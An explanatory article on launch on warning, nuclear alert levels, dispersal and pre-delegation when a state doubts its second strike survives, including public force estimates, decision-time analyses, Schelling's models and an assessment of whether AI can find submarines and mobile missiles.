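# Launch on warning and raised nuclear alert when a state doubts its second strike

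## What are launch on warning, alert levels, dispersal and pre-delegation?

Launch on warning is the practice of firing nuclear weapons when sensors report incoming enemy missiles, before any warhead has exploded. A state may turn to it if its leaders fear that an enemy could destroy their nuclear weapons before they could use them. Such a state can also raise its alert level, so that its forces could fire sooner. It can disperse its forces by moving missiles, bombers or submarines out of their known bases, and it can pre-delegate by giving lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union developed these practices during the Cold War. Interest in them has revived, partly because artificial intelligence (AI) might help a state to find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or to break into the computers and radio links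 that the rival's leaders would use to order a launch.

### How nuclear forces survive an attack

All these steps protect the second strike, which is nuclear retaliation with the forces that remain after an enemy's nuclear attack. Planners worry about a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them (the technical literature speaks of counterforce). Survivability is the chance that a weapon, and the means to order its launch, will come through an enemy's first attack. An intact missile is useless if nobody with authority to launch it is alive, or if the order cannot reach the crew.

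A silo is a hardened underground shaft that holds one long-range missile. Its location is known, so the missile can escape an attack only by being launched. Silos are protected by their hardening and their number, since an attacker must use at least one warhead on each. Missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads weaken that protection. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, published in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that one such missile could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. The United States has cut its own silo missiles to one warhead each, which makes each silo a less valuable target.

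Mobile launchers are heavy trucks that carry a missile and fire it from the road or from a prepared site. They survive because the enemy does not know where they are, so they are safe only once they have left their garrison. Bombers are easy targets at their air bases, but crews can fly them elsewhere if they have enough warning, and a bomber in the air can still turn back. The sea hides submarines on patrol, but in port they are as exposed as any ship.

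The time pressure therefore falls mostly on silos. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that the US Congress required, says a president would have to choose between using weapons and losing them when warning arrives, the threatened weapons cannot move to safety, and there is still time to order and carry out a launch. US silo missiles meet all three conditions. By the study's account, submarines at sea do not, because no adversary had a credible means of finding them. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) estimates that of about 1,770 deployed US warheads, 400 are on silo missiles, roughly 970 are on submarine missiles, 300 are at bomber bases at home, and about 100 are bombs in Europe. Some of the submarines are in port on any given day, but a president who lost every silo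 would still have a large force if the submarines at sea stayed hidden.

### Launch on warning, launch under attack, riding out

Under launch on warning, leaders fire before the first explosion, on the evidence of sensors alone. Riding out an attack means absorbing it and then retaliating with whatever is left, hours or days later if necessary. Launch under attack falls between the two, but its meaning varies. Some writers reserve the term for firing after the first warheads have exploded while others are still in flight. US officials use it for a launch after confirmed warning, which may come before any explosion. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, follows the official sense, describing an option to fire US land-based missiles after Russian missiles have taken off but before they arrive. On that reading, launch under attack means the same as launch on warning but sounds more reassuring.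 Chambers and colleagues found both terms so loaded that they used "employ before destruction" instead.

Having an option is also easily confused with relying on it. Both postures entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). Yet successive administrations have told the public that they do not rely on launching when warning arrives, and have planned forces so that a president could wait. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* accordingly attributes a "launch on warning" posture to the United States, but also cites the Biden administration's 2022 position that presidents need not rely on launch under attack and adds that current policy lets a president ride out a strike. The 2022 wording may not last. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that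 the Pentagon is revising its nuclear employment guidance, although the changes that officials previewed in August 2026 concern regional nuclear options and the targeting of enemy forces more than the timing of retaliation.

### From satellite signal to launch order

Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who spent his later career studying nuclear command, published the most detailed public timeline of a launch on warning. The timeline, in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), begins when a Russian missile lifts off with a flight time of about 30 minutes.

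Within one minute an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume. The data go at once to warning teams at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, at Strategic Command (which runs US nuclear forces) and at the Pentagon's command centre. By minute 4 the teams must rate their confidence that missiles threaten North America as none, medium or high. If it is medium or high, officers alert the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach, which takes until about minute 9. The head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute to brief the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences, mainly civilian deaths in Russia, and to recommend a response.

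Between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight. Their tracks satisfy the rule of two-sensor confirmation ("dual phenomenology" in military jargon), which requires two physically different kinds of sensor to detect an attack before anyone treats it as real. A fault that fools an infrared detector, such as an odd reflection, should not also produce a matching radar track. False alarms have still happened, and confirmation takes time. In Blair's sequence, the radar signal comes 9 to 14 minutes after the satellite signal, and the president's briefing begins on satellite evidence alone.

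The president can deliberate and consult until about minute 17. The emergency conference would normally include the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, according to Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service (2020). Blair adds that some of them fail to join the call in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. None of them has a veto. The chairman helps to authenticate the order but is not in the chain of command, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service report (2024).

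At minute 17 the president names an option to the Pentagon's war room, through the communications case that a military aide carries (the "football"), and proves his or her identity with a code. By minute 20 the war room has sent the order, a message about half the length of a tweet that contains the launch time, the chosen option and the unlocking codes. Missile crews check its authenticity, select targets and unlock their missiles by minute 22. The missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads explode at about minute 27, just as the last of these missiles launches. Submarines begin firing only at minute 35 to 40, because they can wait, and bombers reach their launch points many hours later.

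Estimates of the president's share of this time vary with what each author counts. Blair leaves up to seven minutes between the end of the first briefing and the decision. Lewis subtracts the time needed to establish that the attack is real and arrives at two or three minutes at best. The Congressional Research Service (2021) cites analysts who put it at under ten minutes, including the time to absorb the warning. Estimates of the time after the decision vary less. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive released, gave about seven minutes from the president's decision to missiles at high altitude, close to Blair's figures more than four decades later.

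Chambers and colleagues object to accounts like this, in which each step leads directly to the next until a launch. They argue that the president and advisers would go back and forth between the evidence and the options, and that a president may always decline to fire. In their view, real pressure to launch would arise only from a massive strike that seemed likely to succeed, which they thought extremely unlikely. Their objection is fair for the United States of 2019, but it assumes that submarines and the command system would survive, so a state that doubts either cannot rely on it.

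The sequence barely fits within the flight time of a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast. Blair's steps need about five minutes between the president's decision and the first launch from a silo, and ten before the last missile has left. If the flight took 12 minutes, the president would have to decide by minute 7 to launch even one missile before impact, when aides might still be setting up the call. In practice, such a missile would threaten Washington and coastal bases sooner than silos deep inland, so the president, rather than the silos, is at risk in those minutes. An attack that kills the leaders or cuts their link to the nuclear forces is called a decapitation attack. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack on national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time. Blair also expects that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines off the US coast would probably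 escape detection all the way to their targets, leaving no warning to act on.

### What changes when the alert level rises

An alert level describes how quickly forces could fire, which depends on their physical condition and location. A warhead may be on its missile ("mated") or in a storage bunker some distance away. A liquid-fuel missile may be fueled or empty. Crews may be at their consoles around the clock or at home. A submarine may be on patrol or at a pier, a mobile launcher may be in the forest or in its garage, and a bomber may be armed on the runway or parked without weapons.

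States can keep different weapons at different levels of readiness. In the United States, only the silo missiles and the submarines on patrol can fire at very short notice from day to day. Bombers and fighter-bombers need time to prepare, and Strategic Command can bring more of the force to readiness in a crisis. A state that keeps all its warheads in a central depot cannot launch on warning, whatever its leaders declare, because loading a warhead takes far longer than a missile's flight. A state moving towards launch on warning therefore needs warheads mounted on its missiles and crews on duty, as well as satellites, radars and a fast way to pass orders.

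Dispersing nuclear weapons can also raise their alert level, but it doesn't have to. A launcher that drives out of its garrison is harder to hit, and if it carries a mated warhead it is also closer to firing. A submarine at sea can be safe from attack even if its crew would need days to prepare a launch.

### Always and never

The command system consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch. The American abbreviation is NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. The system must ensure that weapons always fire when the proper authority orders it, even during an attack, and never fire otherwise. Scholars call this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help with "always" remove an obstacle to launches that should not happen.

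Coded locks on US weapons, known as permissive action links, serve the "never" side of the trade-off. Since the 1960s they have kept crews from using a weapon without a code, but if the people who hold the codes die, the weapon stays locked. Storing warheads apart from missiles makes an accident or a rogue launch very hard, but concentrates the warheads in a few depots that an enemy could target. Requiring two sensors to confirm an attack guards against error but leaves fewer minutes to respond. Launch on warning and pre-delegation make retaliation more certain but weaken safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized use. Launch on warning gets missiles out of their silos in time by relying on sensor data instead of waiting for explosions. Pre-delegation ensures that someone can answer a decapitation attack, but it increases the number of people who could start a war. Under pre-delegation,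 a commander already holds the authority while the president is still in office, whereas the US line of succession passes the whole office to a new president when the old one dies.

Governments spend heavily on the "always" side because the command system would be high on any attacker's target list. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, nuclear explosions and the electromagnetic pulse they produce could disrupt cables, radio and satellite links at the same time. One American back-up is airborne. In September 2026, crews aboard a Navy E-6B aircraft sent test commands to missile silos in Montana to show that they could launch the missiles if the ground control centres were lost, according to Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2026).

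Safety and military effectiveness do not always conflict. Chambers and colleagues mention warhead designs that improve both, and a submarine that nobody can find gives its government a reason to wait as well as the means to retaliate. The conflict is most severe when a state already doubts that its nuclear forces would survive an attack and the quickest remedies are changes in procedure.

Failures of "never" come in three kinds. An accidental launch results from technical failure or human error, without anyone ordering it. Blair says he personally knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one; if crews had acted on it, the launch would have been accidental. An unauthorised launch is carried out by people who are able to fire but have no right to. In a mistaken launch, the order is genuine and the codes are valid, but the leaders who gave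 it wrongly believe they are under attack. Launch on warning makes this third kind more likely, and locks do not prevent it. Chambers and colleagues also count the opposite failure as miscalculation, when a president hesitates over a true warning and loses an option that mattered.

### Who keeps what ready

Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads stood on high operational alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American and the rest French or British. "Deployed" is a broader category that also includes weapons stored at bomber bases. Readiness varies even among warheads on high alert, and British governments have long described their patrolling submarine as being at several days' notice to fire. The warhead numbers below come from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count for the Federation of American Scientists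 with estimates for early 2026. They are less certain than they used to be, because New START, the treaty under which Washington and Moscow declared their deployed forces, expired in February 2026. The Indian figure is the total stockpile minus the warheads in storage. China's entry is changing the most, as its forces move towards what Beijing calls an early-warning counterstrike, a posture close to launch on warning.

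| State | Deployed / military stockpile | Usual readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 / 4,400 | Many long-range missiles on high alert; short-range warheads in central storage |
| United States | about 1,770 / 3,700 | Silo missiles and patrolling submarines ready at short notice; bombers not on alert |
| France | 280 / 290 | Some submarine warheads on high alert; none normally aboard the aircraft carrier |
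| United Kingdom | 120 / 225 | At least one submarine always on patrol |
| China | 34 / 620 | Most warheads stored apart from missiles; a few possibly mated with mobile units or on a patrolling submarine |
| India | about 12 / 190 | Nearly all in storage; a few may go to sea on one submarine |
| Pakistan | 0 / 170 | Warheads in central storage, not mated |
| Israel | 0 / 90 | Undeclared arsenal; readiness not publicly known |
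| North Korea | 0 / 60 | None counted as deployed; readiness not publicly known |

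## Why would doubt about survival push a state to launch sooner?

A government that trusts its hidden weapons can take its time over a warning of attack. If the warning is true, its submarines and mobile launchers will still be there an hour later. Once it loses that trust, it has only minutes in which to use the weapons that it expects to lose. The case for launching sooner rests on five claims:

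1. A rival holds back because it expects at least a certain number of warheads to survive its attack and hit it in return.
2. The state has come to believe that fewer than that number would survive.
3. Launching on warning would get enough missiles away before the rival's warheads arrive.
4. The state has no safer way to make up the shortfall in time.
5. Launching on warning prevents more attacks than it causes mistaken launches.

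Any of the five can be false.

### An invented force

A hypothetical state has 220 warheads, with 100 in silos, 60 on mobile launchers and 60 on submarines. Its planners expect 5% of the silo warheads, 50% of those on launchers and 90% of those on submarines to survive a disarming strike, leaving 5 + 30 + 54 = 89. Its leaders think 50 are enough to deter the rival, so they can ride out an attack and have no reason to accept the dangers of launching on warning.

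Then the planners conclude from intelligence reports that the rival's AI can pick out launchers and submarines in sensor data. They cut the expected survival rate to 10% for launchers and 30% at sea. The expected number of surviving weapons drops to 5 + 6 + 18 = 29, although neither side has built, fired or lost a weapon.

The silos now matter more. Let *w* be the probability that the sequence from satellite signal to launch works in time. All the silo missiles escape if it works, and 5% of them survive if it fails. The silos therefore contribute 100 × (*w* + (1 − *w*) × 0.05) warheads on average.

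| Expectation and posture | Silos | Launchers | Sea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden forces safe, riding out | 5 | 30 | 54 | 89 |
| Hidden forces exposed, riding out | 5 | 6 | 18 | 29 |
| Hidden forces exposed, launch on warning, *w* = 0.7 | 71.5 | 6 | 18 | 95.5 |
| Hidden forces exposed, launch on warning, *w* = 0.2 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 48 |

The total passes 50 once *w* exceeds about 0.22. Schelling (1980) had used a similar method in *The strategy of conflict*, measuring a force by the number of missiles he expected to remain after an enemy's first strike. By that measure, he wrote, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

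The totals are averages, which makes the threshold of 50 look much sharper than it is. Under launch on warning, either all the silo missiles get away or nearly all of them are lost, so the state never ends up with the average. With *w* at 0.7, it has a 70% chance of keeping 124 warheads and a 30% chance of keeping 29. Leaders who want to be sure of 50 therefore have only a 70% chance of getting them. For the attacker, even *w* = 0.2 means a one-in-five chance of facing 124 warheads, which may be enough to deter it.

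### Which fear favours which response

Launch on warning suits a state that fears its weapons will be detected, because missiles in silos don't need to be hidden. But a state that expects a cyber attack or a strike on its capital to interrupt the launch sequence has to assume a low *w*, and at *w* = 0.2 the total stays just below 50.

A broken command system also reduces the retaliation a state can expect after riding out an attack. In the first row, 89 warheads survive. If an order to fire would reach them only 30% of the time, the state can expect to retaliate with about 27. Launch on warning at *w* = 0.2 raises that to about 46, if the two failures are independent. Pre-delegation raises it to about 80 if it lets crews use 90% of the surviving weapons.

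A state with both fears gets only about 28 warheads from launch on warning alone and about 26 from pre-delegation alone. It could combine the two by letting officers fire the silo missiles on their own reading of the sensors. If that brought *w* back to 0.7, the state could expect to retaliate with about 93 warheads. This is the only procedural fix for both fears, but it is also the most dangerous, because national leaders would no longer decide whether to believe a warning.

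Dispersal addresses a narrower worry, that the rival could catch the launchers in their garrisons. If the planners cut the launchers' survival rate for that reason, driving them out might restore it to 50% and bring the total from 29 back to 53. Dispersal helps little if the rival can follow the launchers along the roads.

| What the state fears | Response that fits | What defeats the response |
|---|---|---|
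| The rival can find submarines at sea and launchers in the field | Launch on warning from silos | Slow or blinded warning, or a force without silos |
| The rival would catch launchers in garrison and submarines in port | Dispersal and a higher alert level | Detection that also works away from base |
| An attack would kill the leaders or cut their links to the forces | Pre-delegation | Too few surviving weapons for the commanders to fire |

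Whether launching sooner would help depends on which weapons a state has. Britain carries all its warheads on submarines, so launch on warning would do little for it even if it doubted they could stay hidden. The design of the command system matters too. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex networks, and networks that also serve other purposes, raise the risk of inadvertent escalation or accidental use. A state that spreads out its network so that a single strike cannot disable it may therefore weaken the incentive for deliberate escalation but increase these other risks.

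### When the gain is worth the risk

Being able to launch more missiles before they are destroyed is worthwhile only if it makes an attack less likely. If a mistaken launch would be about as ruinous as an attack, launch on warning makes the state safer than riding out an attack only when it lowers the yearly chance of attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of mistaken launch.

For instance, leaders might put the chance of attack at 10 in 10,000 a year and believe that launch on warning would cut it by 6, to 4 in 10,000. If the new posture adds a 10 in 10,000 chance of mistaken launch, the yearly chance of nuclear war rises from 10 to 14 in 10,000. The gain can never exceed the original risk of attack, so a state that thinks an attack very unlikely can justify almost no added risk of mistaken launch. A government that cares about the people it would kill by mistake can justify even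 less.

Doubt about survival affects the case for launching sooner through *a*, the chance of attack. With 89 expected survivors, that chance is already small, so launch on warning can reduce it only a little. With 29 it may be larger, but nobody can say by how much. Twenty-nine warheads could destroy 29 cities, and the rival's planners would know that more might survive than they expected. Much of the disagreement about launch on warning is about how large *a* is. If a few dozen probable survivors deter as well as 89, the state has lost no deterrence that a faster launch could restore.

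Leaders face a similar trade-off in the minutes after an alarm, and a rule from Schelling fits it. A calculating player should hold fire as long as the odds that the other side is attacking are lower than the ratio of the harm from wrongly attacking to the harm from wrongly holding back. If wrongly attacking is 20 times as bad, leaders should fire only when the odds exceed 20 to 1, or about 95% certainty. Doubt about survival makes wrongly holding back worse, because the state expects to have fewer weapons left after an attack. If the ratio falls to 4 to 1, leaders need only 80% certainty. A state that doubts its second strike would then launch on weaker evidence, even if its sensors and procedures stayed the same.

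### Why belief is enough

In the invented example, the planners changed their posture because their estimate changed, and they would have done so whether or not the rival's AI worked. Geist and Lohn (2018) made this point in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, after the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, held three workshops on AI and nuclear weapons in 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants. They argued that a system for tracking and targeting a rival's launchers needs only to look capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that already does.

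They argue that a tracking system that works only some of the time causes more fear than one that plainly fails, because the other side must guess how often it succeeds, and planners guess cautiously when the survival of their deterrent is at stake. Its owner cannot dispel that fear by promising never to use it, because the other side cannot be sure the promise will be kept. Participants agreed that the risk is greatest just after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely.

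Geist and Lohn also expected the fear to be greater if conventional weapons could destroy the launchers, because a conventional threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one. They calculated that an attacker would have to place its weapons very close to the launchers and would have only minutes to strike. A buildup of such forces around a country's borders could persuade its leaders that they must use their missiles or lose them.

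Russia has been cited as an example of a state that acted on such a fear. Around 2000, Moscow expected its mobile missiles to survive an attack and planned to scrap its large silo-based ones. On one reading of the record, anxiety about American technology later led it to invest in heavy silo missiles again and to count on launching them during an attack.

The workshop participants disagreed about whether AI could track launchers. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that learn to produce convincing fakes, thought states would always be able to fool a tracker. Believing the first group can alarm a government, while a government that believes the second regains confidence that its launchers would survive, whether or not its tricks would work.

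The claim that the mere impression of a detection capability may undermine deterrence is plausible, but it has had little testing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) repeat it in *Against racing to AGI*, which argues that no state gains by racing to build AI that matches the best humans in every field. They list nuclear instability among the harms of racing, and they expect AI-based intelligence to push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert. For the claim about impressions, however, they cite Geist and Lohn, who were themselves reporting expert judgement, so the two papers are not independent support.

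One experiment is evidence against this effect. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied what the players knew about a rival power's use of AI and found no observable effect on strategy. But that information concerned AI across the rival's whole national security system. Players told specifically that the rival could track their submarines might have behaved differently.

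### Reciprocal fear

The break-even rule assumes that the rival won't change its behaviour in response to the state's posture. In practice, the rival sees that the state might fire by mistake, and may shorten its own launch times. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears can reinforce each other until they produce a war that neither side wants.

Thomas Schelling pictured a householder with a gun who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, yet each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. A small initial suspicion would seem to grow with every round of this reasoning.

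Schelling found that doubt about survival does not push players to launch sooner if they calculate well and know the risks. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5 and falling victim to one −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether from irrationality, a secret wish for war or a blunder. If that chance is 20% for both, waiting is worth 0.64 to each and attacking 0.4, so both wait. Each knows that the other has made the same calculation, so their fear does not grow. At 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. War is certain if either side's chance is above 50%. If both are below 50%, their reasoning about each other adds nothing to the original risk.

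He did find a spiral when he assumed that frightened people are more likely to shoot and that seeing a frightened opponent is itself frightening, so the danger rises on both sides. He found another in a group that decides by vote, where chance affects who is present and more members favor attacking as the threat rises.

Imperfect warning produces a spiral even when every decision is rational, and this result bears most directly on launch on warning. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. For a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely will therefore set its system to miss fewer attacks and accept more false alarms. This raises its rival's risk of being attacked by mistake, so the rival usually does the same.

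In Schelling's model, when the risks are small and the rival's own warning is reliable, each point of improvement in detecting real attacks justifies an extra false-alarm risk roughly equal to the chance of attack multiplied by the loss from being surprised. Doubt about survival increases that loss, and the rival's adjustment increases the chance of attack, so AI that threatens one side's hidden forces can make both sides readier to believe an alarm.

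The adjustments may settle, but at a point where both sides run more risk than they need to. If the two were equally trustworthy and had to have identical systems, they would do best to agree to have no warning system at all, provided they could enforce the agreement. Enforcement is difficult because the agreement concerns how much evidence leaders will demand in a future emergency, which an outsider cannot inspect.

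### The "use them or lose them" dispute

Fear of losing its weapons is a weak basis for predicting that a state's leaders will strike first, though people often summarize the argument as "use them or lose them." A government that launches its silo missiles because they might be attacked makes an attack certain, from every weapon the rival has left, and loses the country the missiles were meant to protect. Even if enemy warheads are already on their way to the silos, launching against the rival's cities removes any reason the rival had to spare the state's own.

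The result for calculating players supports this objection, since fear of the other side's fear gave neither of them a reason to attack. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) also supports it, reporting a wargame with 580 players in which uncertainty and fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentives for pre-emption. A wargame cannot reproduce the stakes of a real crisis, and the players worried more about their computers than their submarines. This one is still the most direct evidence on how people behave when they doubt their nuclear forces, and it counts against the slogan.

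A state can launch sooner without anyone wanting to strike first. Leaders adopt launch on warning in peacetime to discourage an attack, and they hope never to carry out the threat. But if an alarm later convinces them that an attack has begun, they expect destruction whether they fire or not, so the risk of provoking it does little to restrain them. If the alarm is false, their launch would bring on the destruction they thought was already coming. Rational players make the same error in Schelling's warning-system model, where they fire on alarms that they have deliberately made more frequent.

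If retaliation is pointless once a rival's missiles are in the air, the rival may doubt that leaders would go through with it. Launch on warning would then deter less than the number of weapons it could launch suggests. A government can make the threat more believable by drilling the response until it is nearly automatic, or by handing the launch decision to commanders or machines, but each of these steps makes it harder to stop a launch after a false alarm.

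On balance, the objection defeats "use them or lose them" as a reason to expect a deliberate first strike. It is much weaker against the claim that worried states will shorten their launch times, because governments make that choice long before any launch.

### From doubt to riskier uses of AI

Doubt about a second strike may also affect how much a state entrusts to AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the less confidence nuclear-armed states have in their second strike, the more likely they are to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. The logic resembles the break-even rule. AI that reads warning data or steers a crewless nuclear weapon offers speed and endurance but sacrifices some reliability. A state that can safely wait has little reason to give up reliability for speed.

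He places the United States at the confident end. Its officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. Russian interest in crewless nuclear submarines and bombers could stem from Moscow's belief that its conventional forces are weaker. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation because they see themselves as vulnerable.

Horowitz also notes that even if every submarine stays hidden, a government may fear that, if AI speeds up conventional war, it could lose too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. That fear favours both launch on warning and pre-delegation. He also gives the counter-argument that war plans already allow for conventional defeat and for decisions under pressure, so a faster defeat need not undermine deterrence. This counter-argument is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share a command system,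 since even a purely conventional war could then put nuclear command at risk.

Other considerations count against his main claim. Militaries want weapons that work and stay under their control, and they know more than they used to about how algorithms fail, so even a state that fears decapitation might refuse to automate its warning. He also expects people to trust a technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about the right amount as they gain experience. A worried state that adopts AI in the first of these stages runs the greatest risk, because it is relying on the machine for speed when operators are least inclined to question it.

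Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence to test any of this does not yet exist, and his own account contains a rival explanation. Autocrats who distrust their soldiers may want machines in the chain of command whether or not they fear a disarming strike. Russia and North Korea are autocracies that also have reasons to feel vulnerable, so it is hard to tell from their choices which motive is driving them. Pakistan, the other country he names, still stores its warheads apart from its missiles, which shows that a state can feel exposed for decades and still choose not to keep its weapons ready for quick launch.

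## Can AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

The planners in the invented example cut their estimate of their submarines' survival rate from 90% to 30% because they thought a rival's AI could find them. The published research does not support so large a cut for American submarines. China, whose fleet is smaller and noisier, has more cause for concern, as does any state whose mobile launchers have only a few roads to hide on.

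### Listening for a quiet submarine

Seawater absorbs light and radio waves but carries sound a long way, so navies search for submarines mainly with passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. A row of underwater microphones (hydrophones) picks up the faint, steady tones of a submarine's machinery and propeller, mixed with the noise of waves, ships and animals. A computer shifts the recordings slightly in time so that sound from one direction adds together while noise from other directions partly cancels out, then searches the result for tones that last. An operator who sets a lower detection threshold will catch more submarines but also get more false alarms.

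Machine learning helps with the search for faint tones because a neural network trained on recordings can pick out patterns that a fixed rule would miss. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026), a paper on using language models in passive detection, reports that deep networks have improved the detection of sounds that are weak relative to background noise. It also explains that a navy can't simply adapt a commercial audio model, because those models are designed around human hearing. They respond to loud, prominent sounds and miss the faint, regular ones that sonar depends on. A navy would need recordings of the submarines it wants to find, and the quietest ones are the hardest to record.

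Better software can also extend detection range by less than it improves sensitivity. Sound that spreads in every direction weakens with the square of the distance, so a program that can detect a tone four times fainter can detect the same submarine from only twice as far away. Deep water can trap sound in a layer, where it spreads mainly sideways and weakens roughly in proportion to distance, so the same program could quadruple the range there.

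The US Navy used hydrophones to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Pimpale's online essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) recounts that early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans had laid hydrophones. In the 1980s, longer-range missiles let the submarines stay in defended home waters, known as bastions. The Americans tried to track them there with towed hydrophones, attack submarines and taps on undersea cables. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s claimed that his staff knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were.

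Quieter submarines have since undone much of that advantage. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) finds that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking despite better sonar, and that nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. He argues that signal processing cannot fully make up for quieter machinery and a noisier sea, because fluctuations in the ocean limit what any algorithm can recover. Warming water may also help submarines. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that it shortens acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

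Active sonar can detect even a silent submarine, because it sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. But the pulse reveals the searcher's position, and hull coatings absorb part of it. Pimpale estimates that low-frequency systems have a range of roughly 50 to 100 km, although the exact figures are secret. At a range of 100 km, one ship covers about 31,000 square kilometres. Watching the South China Sea (about 3.5 million square kilometres) would take more than 110 ships, working in waters that China defends.

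### Magnets, wakes and lasers

Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, found in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*, 2026) that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve submarine detection, and that the improvement is incremental. He judges that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

*Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, which Sanchez wrote for a seminar, is a broad survey with order-of-magnitude estimates for each technology. Quantum sensors and better hydrophones fail because they do not address the current technical limits on detecting submarines. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future. Other researchers' figures show how large these gaps are.

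Magnetic detectors look for the small distortion a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that conventional instruments can detect a hull with reduced magnetism at a few hundred metres. Superconducting quantum detectors might reach a few kilometres, and a sensor at the theoretical limit perhaps 10 km. Natural variations in the Earth's field are far larger than the signal. AI could help to subtract them, but the signal would still weaken with the cube of the distance.

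Fetter and Sankaran then estimate how many drones a navy would need to search for submarines with a sensor that reliably detects them within 5 km. American submarines can stay within range of Russian targets anywhere in almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean. A drone aircraft flying at 120 km/h would scan a strip 10 km wide, covering about 29,000 square kilometres a day. Scanning the whole area daily would take about 10,000 aircraft in constant flight, or 100,000 underwater drones moving at a tenth of the speed. Stefanick puts the area at only tens of millions of square kilometres, but even 30 million would need 1,000 aircraft. A submarine moving at 5 knots could travel more than 200 km between daily scans.

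A moving submarine also raises slight waves at the surface, which radar satellites might detect. Fetter and Sankaran put the height of these waves at 0.1 to 0.2 metres for a shallow, fast submarine. A satellite could perhaps detect them in its highest-resolution mode, but that mode covers so little sea that the operator must already know where to look. A submarine travelling at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, and submarines on patrol rarely need to move fast.

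Blue-green lasers can reach into the sea from above, to about 200 metres according to Pimpale, who mentions a Chinese project that aims for 500. Reaching that depth is hard because the light must cross the extra distance twice and loses a fixed share of its strength with every metre. If the light loses 2% per metre, roughly the figure for the clearest ocean, an echo from 500 metres is nearly 200,000 times fainter than one from 200. Cloud blocks the laser completely.

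Sanchez's conclusion is most secure for sensors that fall short by a factor of a thousand or more. His estimates are too rough to show how much AI will improve sonar, and his evidence on that question comes from unclassified research, while navies keep their best results secret. According to the published summary, his reassuring conclusion applies only to submarine forces that are survivable today.

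### Would cheap sensors change the balance?

Pimpale expects the balance to shift toward detection by the mid-2030s. In his scenario, AI does most routine office work and programming, and either the United States or China is well ahead. The leader uses AI to automate most of the engineering behind radar satellites, laser satellites and underwater drones, cuts their unit costs by orders of magnitude, and deploys them within two to four years. A new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with AI's help, so the other side's submarines would be detectable for a time.

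He expects software to combine weak clues from several kinds of sensor, none of them decisive alone. In principle this works. Suppose a patch of sea has a 1-in-10,000 chance of holding a submarine, and three independent sensors each pick up something that is ten times likelier if a submarine is there. Together they raise the chance to about 1 in 11. But a sensor that is out of range supplies no clue to combine. If a slow, deep submarine leaves no detectable wave, increasing the number of cheap satellites looking for one from ten to a thousand won't help find it.

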